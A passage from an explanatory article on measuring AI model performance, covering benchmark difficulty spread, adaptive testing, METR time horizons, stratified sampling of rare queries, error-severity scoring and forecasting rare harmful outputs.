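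An evaluator can calculate *W* from the questions but seldom knows *L*, which can be very large if one model's accuracy collapses beyond some difficulty. The ranking can change only if one model is better at some difficulties and worse at others, as C is. Sun and colleagues warn about such reversals, but they measure difficulty with the one-parameter formula, which assumes that the more capable model does better at every difficulty. If that formula were exactly right, changing the mix could change the size of a lead but not the ranking.

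To test whether rankings change in practice, they removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to spread the difficulties more evenly. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the models' average scores on the other seven. For the benchmark Minerva-Math, the rank correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.65 when they removed the same number of questions at random. For the other seven benchmarks, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 on average. But the largest of the 12 models has more than 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and most benchmarks will put models that different in roughly the right order. Rankings of closely matched models might depend more on the mix of difficulties.

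### What the 25 benchmarks contain

Sun and colleagues compared each benchmark with a uniform spread of difficulty. For example, if four questions have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the evenly spaced targets are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The questions would have to move by 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, an average of about 0.24. They also measured the largest difficulty gap between neighboring questions, which is 0.8 in this example.

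Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from a uniform spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. These five show the range:

| | Number of questions | Distance from uniform | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 | 0.178 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
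| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Of the 25 benchmarks, ScienceQA has the least uniform spread of question difficulty but no large gaps, while CORE-Bench Hard has a large gap despite being the closest to uniform. Half of AIME24's difficulty range lies in its five largest gaps. Some gaps are inevitable with only 30 questions, but size isn't the only cause of gaps, since the largest gap in the typical benchmark was nearly four times as wide as in a random sample of the same size from a uniform distribution.

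The distance from uniform is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones, and it tends to grow with the number of questions. If difficulties followed a bell curve exactly, the distance would be about 0.06 for 30 questions and 0.14 for 4,000. The larger set contains more extreme questions, so rescaling its range to run from 0 to 1 squeezes the rest toward the middle. All ten benchmarks above 0.10 have at least 164 questions, and all six with 50 or fewer are below 0.10. Benchmark size may therefore explain part of what looks like a poor mix.

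### The case for a uniform spread

Sun and colleagues justify the uniform target with a worst-case argument. Suppose an evaluator knows only that one model leads another by 5 points on average across the difficulty scale. The whole lead might come from the hardest third of the scale, where it would be 15 points. A benchmark with 10% of its questions in that third would then show a lead of 1.5 points. Uniform weights would show the 5-point lead wherever it comes from, and Sun and colleagues prove that any other weights would show less in some cases.

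The proof depends heavily on starting with a lead "on average across the difficulty scale". That average already gives every part of the scale equal weight, so the theorem shows that uniform weights are best for preserving a uniformly weighted lead. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who started with the lead averaged over users' questions would conclude that the benchmark should match those questions.

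Whether questions are uniformly spread in difficulty also depends on the scale, and neither IRT difficulty nor failure rate is the natural one. For a model of ability 0, consider questions with IRT difficulties from −4 to 4, before any rescaling. If the difficulties are evenly spread, a quarter of the questions have failure rates between 27% and 73%. If the failure rates are instead evenly spread from the easiest question to the hardest, nearly half do.

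A single question can also change the result, because the hardest question sets the top of the scale. Suppose the difficulties in a large set of questions are perfectly uniform, and someone adds a question twice as far from the easiest as the previous hardest was. Rescaling then moves all the other questions into the lower half of the scale. The distance from uniform rises from almost 0 to about 0.25, though the new question hardly affects any model's score.

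Sun and colleagues recommend uniform weights only when nothing is known about the target, and they accept an uneven mix if it matches the benchmark's purpose. A company with logs of its users' questions knows something about the target, and can weight questions by frequency or by how serious an error would be.

### Improvements that a benchmark misses

AIME24 has no problems in a range that covers 0.179 of its difficulty scale. Suppose that further training raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 80% on problems in that range and changes nothing else. The model's chance of solving each of the 30 AIME24 problems stays the same, so repeated attempts will never reveal the improvement. If an improvement covers a range wider than the largest gap between problems on the scale, at least one problem must fall within it, and enough attempts will detect the change. Sun and colleagues prove that the width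 of the largest gap is the exact limit on how wide an undetectable improvement can be.

This is a worst case, since most improvements are probably not so narrow. In the IRT formula, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 increases its accuracy on questions of every difficulty, by 23 points at difficulty 0 or 1 and by 7 points at difficulty 3. A benchmark with a gap would still show such a broad improvement.

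To fill gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions of about the right difficulty. The models from the original fit tried each new version, and the researchers estimated its difficulty from the results. GPT-5.4 checked the answers, and at least three human experts reviewed each selected question. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the 35% possible with perfectly placed questions. A simpler rewriting method reduced it by 17.5%.

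The researchers also tested whether filling a gap helps detect progress. They lightly trained three models to improve near a gap in one of three AIME sets, and tested them 32 times on each problem before and after training.

| | Gain on the original 30 problems | Gain with one problem added |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B on AIME24 | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Phi-4 on AIME25 | 1.0 points | 3.7 points |
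| Llama 3.1 8B on AIME26 | 0.2 points | 3.4 points |

None of the three gains was statistically significant on the original sets, but all three were significant with the extra problem. A problem added by the simpler method didn't reveal any of them.

One problem among 31 can raise the average gain this much only if the model improves enormously on that problem. The published averages imply that OLMo solved the added problem in 23 more of its 32 attempts after training, and Phi-4 in 27 more. Llama went from solving it in none of its attempts to all 32. The average over the original problems hardly changed, so the training probably covered something very similar to the added problem. The experiment confirms that a question in the right place can reveal a narrow improvement, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces improvements this narrow, or that the models improved on other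 problems of the same difficulty.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Other versions of IRT also estimate how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This property is called discrimination. If a question has discrimination *a* and difficulty *b*, a model of ability *θ* has this chance of answering it correctly:

$$P = \text{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Higher discrimination makes the chance of success rise more steeply around the question's difficulty. Discrimination and difficulty together determine the question's information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the model's ability:

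$$\text{information} = a^2 P(1-P)$$

A question provides the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, because the result is then hardest to predict. For a model of ability 2, a question with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2 provides 0.25 units of information. A question with the same discrimination and difficulty −1 provides only about 0.045, since the model will almost certainly get it right. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of total information, so 44 questions of difficulty 2 give about the same margin of error as 246 of difficulty −1.

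Adaptive tests, which schools and universities already use, choose each question based on the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. Their test, Fluid Benchmarking, starts every model with the same question. After each answer, it estimates the model's ability and selects the remaining question that is most informative at that ability, so stronger models soon get harder questions.

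Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. To check the results, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests similar abilities. With ten questions, the average error was 10.1 places for Fluid Benchmarking and 20.0 for ordinary accuracy on randomly selected questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1. Adaptive testing therefore helps most when evaluators can use only a few questions. It also made scores fluctuate much less from one point in training to the next.

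Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most faulty questions. A random selection of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and an adaptive selection contained 0.01. When the official answer is wrong, stronger models may do no better than weaker ones, so the question has low discrimination and Fluid Benchmarking rarely selects it.

The same rule could exclude sound questions about rare subjects. A model's ability to name a small town's market day may depend more on whether its training text included the town's website than on its general ability. If a question about the market day had a discrimination of 0.3, it could provide at most 0.0225 units of information, about one-eleventh of the maximum for a question with a discrimination of 1. An adaptive test would treat it much like a mislabeled question. Hofmann and colleagues didn't compare common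 and rare subjects, so how often this happens is unknown.

Rare questions can go unmeasured even if their discrimination is normal. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a test's pool are rare. A random test of 100 questions would include about five of them, too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from 40%. An adaptive test might include none, because it selects questions without considering how often people ask them. Its ability score would still seem to apply to all 1,000 questions.

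Adaptive tests can also run out of suitable questions for the strongest models. Hofmann and colleagues note that the questions none of the original 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test doesn't rank them by difficulty. They recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from newer models.

### What difficulty leaves out

Difficulty estimated from models' answers does not show how often people ask a question. If half of all models can answer a question that a million people ask each day, and half can answer one that a single person asks each year, IRT gives the two questions the same difficulty. A benchmark's questions could therefore be spread evenly across difficulty levels without including any rare ones.

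Filling gaps in a benchmark's difficulty doesn't necessarily add new subjects. One problem that Sun and colleagues used has six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard, and the rewritten version has seven on a 9 × 9 board. The new problem has the right difficulty but shows little about how models handle unfamiliar subjects.

A single ability score can also hide a weakness on rare material. The one-parameter formula gives the imaginary models A and B almost the same ability, although model A gets 60% of rare questions right and model B only 40%. It assigns the rare questions a higher difficulty, because the two models average 50% on them and 98.5% on the frequent ones. But it predicts a score of about 50% on rare questions for both models, which is 10 points too low for model A and 10 points too high for model B.

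An evaluator could discover this by comparing predicted and actual accuracy on the rare questions alone, but would first have to know which questions are rare. Adding a second ability to the formula might also help, if enough models had answered enough rare questions. But most of Sun and colleagues' fits with several abilities were unstable, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities than with one.

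### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Two of the best-known current measures of AI progress also place models on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from about 40 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, partly as a way to detect sudden accelerations in progress. It resembles IRT, except that whole benchmarks take the place of individual questions:

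$$\text{expected score} = \text{logistic}\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

A benchmark's slope determines how well it separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. ARC-AGI therefore separates such models better, but only within a narrow range of capability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

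The index allows comparisons between models that took different tests, even years apart. But averaging the questions within each benchmark can hide a weakness on rare ones, and combining the benchmarks into the index can hide it further. Even if a whole benchmark tested rare knowledge and a capable model did badly on it, the formula would treat much of the shortfall as noise. Epoch's separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics can reveal a weakness in either field, but neither separates rare questions from frequent ones.

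METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which this curve crosses 50%. Suppose that a model's curve is

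$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}(3 - 0.5\log_2 t)$$

where *t* is human time in minutes. Its horizon is 64 minutes, because log₂ 64 is 6 and the expression in parentheses is then 0. The curve predicts 73% success on 16-minute tasks and 27% on tasks of a little over four hours, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in an hour.

The time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a form of item response theory that allowed a nonlinear relationship between human time and AI difficulty. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going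 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon. A reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

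In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its tasks, too, included relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because, in IRT terms, most of the tasks had become too easy to provide much information about such a capable model.

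METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody could have inferred either weakness from a time horizon based on software tasks with checkable answers.

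## How to sample and weight an evaluation

The mix of questions can change an average a great deal even when the model stays the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are questions that an AI model can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model has to work out an answer from what it knows on either side, and the risk of error grows with the length of the span. Suppose the bridge has one span of 2 meters and one of 8. An engineer who averages the two gets 5 meters. Someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average per meter walked is higher:

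$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

If anything over 6 meters is too dangerous for this person, they should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average suggests it is safe.

Gans concludes that users run into a model's weaknesses more often than its average suggests, which is true if their questions fall evenly along the bridge. If 90% of the questions fall on the short span, the average length of the span they fall on is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 meters, about half the engineer's figure.

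### The gap around a typical question

In the full version of his model, Gans places pylons at random along a line, with an average of *λ* pylons per unit of length, so the average gap is 1/*λ*. Questions fall evenly along the line. The expected distance from a question to the next pylon is 1/*λ* on each side, because the pylons' positions don't depend on where the question falls. The expected gap around a question is therefore 2/*λ*, twice the average gap. Bus passengers meet the same effect, known as the inspection paradox, because more of them arrive during long gaps between buses than during short ones.

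For other patterns of gaps, the result is

$$\text{average gap around a question} = \text{average gap} \times (1 + \text{CV}^2)$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The two spans of the bridge have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so CV is 0.6, and 5 × 1.36 gives 6.8 again. With random pylons, CV is 1 and the average doubles. In Gans's model, the average squared error within a gap is proportional to the gap's length. An evaluator who tests every gap equally often will therefore find half the squared error that users experience, and a company that relies on such a test may adopt a model that makes its employees worse off.

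A small change to the model reverses this result. Suppose that the number of questions in a gap is proportional to its length raised to the power *a*. With random pylons,

$$\text{average gap around a question} = \frac{1 + a}{\lambda}$$

as long as *a* is greater than −1. Gans's case is *a* = 1, where a gap twice as long receives twice as many questions. If every gap receives the same number, *a* is 0 and users meet the average gap. If *a* is −0.5, so that a gap four times as long receives half as many questions, users meet gaps half as long as the average.

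Ordinary use is probably closer to the reversed case, because people tend to ask about subjects they also write about, and models know those best. But use by a specialist who works mostly on obscure subjects may be closer to Gans's case. His paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how questions are distributed. His main practical advice is to score each kind of question separately and then weight the scores by how often users ask each kind, and this holds in either case.

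### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 questions to test model A from the opening example, which gets 98% of frequent queries and 60% of rare ones right. The evaluator knows that 5% of queries are rare but doesn't know the model's accuracy. The usual method is to draw a separate random sample from each stratum and combine the results:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.95\,\hat{p}_{\text{frequent}} + 0.05\,\hat{p}_{\text{rare}}$$

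Here *W*<sub>h</sub> is the stratum's share of traffic, and *p̂*<sub>h</sub> is the share of its sampled questions that the model gets right. The variance of this estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

where *p*<sub>h</sub> is the model's true accuracy in the stratum and *n*<sub>h</sub> is the number of questions sampled from it. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the true value. (The formula leaves out a correction that matters only when the sample is a large part of the available questions.)

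The evaluator could split the questions in proportion to traffic, with 50 rare ones, or equally, with 500. A third option, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most precise overall score. Neyman allocation makes each stratum's sample proportional to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its results:

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

For model A, this product is 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.133 for frequent queries and 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245 for rare ones. Rare queries therefore make up 15.6% of the test.

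| Allocation | Rare questions | Frequent questions | Standard error, rare accuracy | Standard error, frequent accuracy | Standard error, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 950 | 6.9 points | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Neyman | 156 | 844 | 3.9 points | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 2.2 points | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A 95% confidence interval for accuracy on rare questions would run from about 46% to 74% with the proportional split and from 56% to 64% with the equal split. The overall score would be hardly less precise with the equal split, and still slightly more precise than one from 1,000 queries drawn at random without strata, which has a standard error of 0.61 points. An evaluator who now tests on a random sample could therefore measure accuracy on rare questions well without making the overall score less precise, provided that rare questions are no more expensive to grade.

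The evaluator needs this precision to compare model A with model B, which gets 40% of rare queries right. If each model answers a separate set of 50 rare questions, the standard error of the difference is almost 10 points, so a true gap of 20 points would be statistically significant only about half of the time. With 500 rare questions each, the standard error is 3 points, and the same gap would almost always be significant.

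None of the splits in the table changes the expected score. In the equal split, model A gets about 490 frequent questions and 300 rare ones right. The raw average is 79%, but weighting the two accuracies by traffic gives the expected 96.1%, because each frequent answer then counts 19 times as much as each rare one. Evaluators can therefore decide how many questions to sample from a stratum based on how precisely they need to know the model's accuracy there, and set the weights separately, based on what the overall score should represent.

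### Choosing the split before knowing the accuracy

Neyman allocation is hard to use in practice because it depends on the accuracies that the test is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a two-step solution to a related problem, deciding how many variations of each question to ask a model. The evaluator first asks a few variations of every question to estimate how much the results vary, then uses those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget.

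When answers are scored as right or wrong, a small first step can lead to a badly skewed allocation of the remaining questions. A model that is right 98% of the time in a stratum has a 90% chance of getting five questions in a row right. If it does, the stratum's estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns that stratum no further questions, even if it accounts for most of the traffic.

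*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) compares allocation methods in a simulation with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. The two-step method's mean squared error was between 4 and 38 times that of the ideal allocation, while equal allocation's was only 36% to 49% higher than the ideal. The paper's own method chooses one question at a time. Before each choice, it draws a plausible standard deviation for each stratum at random, from a range that narrows as results come in. It then picks the stratum where, given those draws, another question would reduce the variance most. In the same simulation, its mean squared error was at most about 14% above the ideal.

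The calculation behind each choice is simple. One more question in a stratum reduces the variance of the overall score by

$$\frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

In the proportional split for model A, one more rare question would reduce the variance 12 times as much as one more frequent question. The advantage shrinks as the number of rare questions grows, and it disappears at about 156.

Morikawa and colleagues also replayed their method on a real set of online comments that a computer program had classified. They split the comments into fifths by how confident the program was. It misclassified 31% of the least confident fifth and 2% of the most confident. Out of 2,000 comments, the ideal allocation took 703 from the least confident fifth, and their method took 695 on average. A simpler method, which always relied on its latest estimates, took 1,506. Equal allocation again did reasonably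 well, with a squared error at most 21% above the ideal.

All of these methods are designed to give a precise average, which is the wrong goal for an evaluator who wants to know about rare questions. If 0.5% of queries were rare, Neyman allocation would include 17 of them in the test of model A, and the standard error on rare accuracy would be about 12 points. Morikawa and colleagues warn that their method can neglect small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum number of questions for each stratum. That minimum depends on the required precision. With 278 questions in a stratum, the standard error is at most 3 points, whatever the model's accuracy there.

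### Four ways to weight the results

Once every stratum has enough questions, the evaluator can calculate several scores from the same answers. The table shows the scores of models A and B under four kinds of weights.

| Weighting | What it estimates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The share of all answers that are right | 96.1% | 96.05% |
| Equal strata | Accuracy when both kinds of question matter equally | 79% | 69.5% |
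| Cost of error, if a rare error costs ten times as much | Harm per 100 queries | 21.9 | 30.95 |
| Cost of error, if a frequent error costs ten times as much | Harm per 100 queries | 21 | 12.5 |
| Worst stratum | Accuracy where the model is weakest | 60% | 40% |

Weighting questions by traffic suits a company that wants to predict how many complaints or corrections to expect. But traffic depends on the model, as in Vafa and colleagues' score for delegated questions, so a model's score can rise because people have stopped asking it the questions they don't trust it to answer.

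Weighting by traffic can also lead developers to improve what already works. Suppose they can add one pylon to the bridge, in the middle of a span. If walkers are spread evenly over the bridge, the average length of the span they are on is 6.8 meters. A pylon in the long, 8-meter span cuts that average to 3.6, while one in the short span cuts it only to 6.6. Gans proves more generally that when questions fall evenly, the best place to add a point is the middle of the longest gap. But if 90% of walkers are on the short span, a pylon there cuts the average from 2.6 meters to 1.7, while one in the long span cuts it only to 2.2, so a developer who optimizes the traffic-weighted score would leave the long span as it is.

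Equal weights prevent this neglect, but the score then depends on how the evaluator draws the strata. If the evaluator divides the rare queries into four bands and leaves the frequent ones in one, rare queries make up 80% of the score, and model A's score falls from 79% to 67.6% with the same answers. The uniform difficulty weights in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* similarly depend on the choice of scale.

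The score on the worst stratum is the right figure for someone who may ask any kind of question and can't tolerate a weak spot, but it is also the figure that chance distorts most. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 strata, and the evaluator tests 50 questions from each. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average, even though the model has no weak stratum. Testing the apparent worst stratum again with new questions removes this distortion. The evaluator must also decide whether a stratum that hardly anyone asks about should determine the result.

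Weighting by the cost of error comes closest to what most people care about, but someone has to estimate the costs. If *L*<sub>h</sub> is the average cost of a wrong answer in stratum *h*, the expected cost per query is

$$\sum_h W_h\,(1-p_h)\,L_h$$

Model A is the better choice if an error on a rare query is more than 95% as harmful as an error on a frequent one. Reasonable people could disagree about how the harms compare, and a developer could choose estimates that favor its own model. Publishing the threshold lets readers judge for themselves.

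### Scoring the severity of errors

Errors within a stratum also vary in how much harm they do, so an evaluator could instead grade the severity of each wrong answer. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. Small imprecisions score up to 1, substantial errors that would mislead a typical reader around 3, and confident fabrications 3.5 or 4. AI judges did most of the grading.

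Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes to describe how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe:

$$\log_{10} N(\text{severity} \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here *N* is the number of errors of at least severity *m*, *a* sets the overall number of errors, and *b* is how quickly *N* falls as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but *b* was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. In the upper part of the scale, where the formula applies, about 22% of DeepSeek's errors above any given severity exceeded it by at least a full point, compared with about 8% of Ministral's.

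Based on the AI judges' scores, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of *b*. Wang emphasizes a higher count, 85 of 210, based on human scores. That count is hard to interpret because the human raters graded only 519 answers from 15 models, and 15 models make only 105 pairs.

The scores are also rather unreliable. Agreement between individual AI judges was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 between human raters. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the new ranking of models by *b* correlated at only 0.16 with the original. An evaluator could more safely report the share of answers with a serious error, using a few clearly defined categories and human checks.

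Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat correctly, with a correlation of 0.44, but they were too low for 17 of the 21 models. Only four predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number. So a developer who sees mostly minor errors on easy questions can't assume that severe errors on hard questions will be as rare as the trend suggests.

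An evaluator who wants to measure harm also has to grade the likely consequences of an answer, because this severity scale only measures how wrong the answer is. A completely invented name for a village goalkeeper would score near 4, while a slightly wrong dose of paracetamol might count as a moderate error, even though it could do more harm.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a model answers all 50 rare questions in a proportional sample correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power 50. Even with an error rate of 6%, the chance is almost 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out an error rate that high. In general, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after *n* trials without an error is about

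$$\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 500 rare questions and no errors, the limit is 0.6%. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 questions.

Only questions from the stratum being measured count towards *n*. A perfect score on 1,000 random queries rules out an overall error rate above about 0.3%, but if the sample contains only about 50 rare queries, their error rate could still be 6%. Asking ten rare questions 50 times each doesn't count as 500 trials, because the repeats provide little information about other rare questions.

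For the most dangerous failures, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon, even one in 10,000 responses may be too many, and developers can't test as many queries as users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in 1% of attempts or in 0.001%. For every query in the test, they estimate this percentage, which they call the query's elicitation probability.

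They then look at how the highest probabilities rise with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for events such as floods, suggests that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that *Q* is 10⁻⁴ for one query in 100 and 10⁻³ for one query in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the most dangerous query in 100,000 will produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, although no query in a test of 1,000 may have done so more than 0.1% of the time.

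Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are imprecise but much more informative than a test that finds no failures. In one set of forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Because the forecasts rely on only ten of the test queries, they can change considerably with the choice of queries.

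*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related calculation. If a share *F* of test queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries will exceed it is 1 − *F*<sup>n</sup>. For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. The calculation worked well on 7,725 queries, made up of 309 requests in 25 wordings each. If wordings of the same request were in both the test and the new queries, this was easier than predicting the risk from untested requests.

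Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people will send. They can predict that a failure too rare to appear in 1,000 queries will appear in 100,000 of the same kind, but not what will happen on a kind of query that the test left out. A rare behavior is also different from a rare query, since a model may fail once in 10,000 attempts at a common request. To forecast failures on rare queries, an evaluator has to sample enough of those queries and then ask each one many times.

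### Practical obstacles

The 1,000-question test requires the evaluator to know which queries are rare and what share of traffic they make up. Usually only the company that runs the assistant has the logs to determine this, and privacy may limit what it can publish. Gans suggests that outsiders start from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare different models' answers, and adjust the mix of prompts to match the users they have in mind. The resulting sample is closer to real use than an exam is, but rare prompts on one website may differ from the rare queries a bank or hospital receives.

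Uncertainty about traffic shares affects the overall score much more than the scores for each stratum. Model A's overall score is 97.2% if rare queries make up 2% of traffic instead of 5%, and 94.2% if they make up 10%, but its accuracy on rare queries is 60% in every case. An outside evaluator can therefore publish the accuracy in each stratum and let each organization apply its own weights.

Even with full access to the logs, the evaluator should define rarity carefully, counting types of question rather than wordings, over a period long enough to smooth out seasonal and news-driven changes. If 30% of the queries labeled rare are common questions in unusual words, and model A answers those as well as it answers other common questions, its measured accuracy on "rare" queries would be 71% instead of 60%. When 5% of traffic is rare, the evaluator has to classify about 10,000 queries to find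 500 rare ones, but a language model can do most of the sorting and people can check a sample of its decisions.

The model's errors may also cluster in a group of questions that the chosen strata don't separate. For example, it might do badly on questions about household appliances from before 2000 but well on other rare subjects. One way to look for such groups is by signs of uncertainty. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times. They grouped the questions it always answered the same way into one stratum and divided the rest into four by how much its answers varied in meaning. They then sampled somewhat more heavily where its answers varied. On average, this took 22.9% fewer expert answers than random sampling to estimate the overall score with the same precision.

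Even if the strata fit poorly, the estimated overall score is still correct on average, only less precise. But the method isn't designed to measure accuracy on rare questions. It never samples one stratum more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another, so a group with 5% of the questions could make up at most about 8% of the test. A small model may also give the same wrong answer ten times to an obscure question, which would put that question in the same stratum as the easiest ones.

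Obscure questions are also expensive to grade. If the cost of each question in stratum *h* is *c*<sub>h</sub>, the best allocation for the overall score becomes

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Suppose the answer to a rare question costs nine times as much to establish as the answer to a frequent one, perhaps because someone has to telephone a town hall. With a budget that would pay for 1,000 frequent questions, this formula gives a sample of about 640 frequent questions and only 40 rare ones, so the standard error for accuracy on rare questions is almost 8 percentage points. To measure that accuracy more precisely, an evaluator would have to accept a less precise overall score or spend more money.

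A larger sample won't correct errors in the answer key. If one in ten of the official answers to rare questions is wrong, a model that is right 60% of the time will score only about 54%. Leaving out questions whose answers nobody can confirm can inflate the score instead. Suppose evaluators can establish the answer to seven in ten rare questions, and the model is right on 70% of those but only 37% of the others. Its measured accuracy will be 70%, though its accuracy on all rare questions is 60%. The evaluator should at least publish how many sampled questions had no confirmed answer, and could spend part of the budget on investigating a few of them thoroughly.

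### What to tell users

A developer that ran the equal split could report that model A was right on 98% of common questions (95% confidence interval 97% to 99%) and 60% of unusual ones (56% to 64%). Gans recommends supplementing the usual average with a usage-weighted score for each main type of user and a measure of how much scores vary between subjects, such as the score that a model exceeds in 90% of them. He would report tests of especially harmful failures separately, because they would have little effect on an average.

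Accuracy by frequency band is useful only if people can tell which band their question is in, and most don't know how often others ask it. Examples would help more than labels, so a chatbot could display a notice that it is often wrong about opening hours in small towns and settings on old appliances. The notice would work best for questions that look easy, because people have the least reason to suspect an error in those answers.

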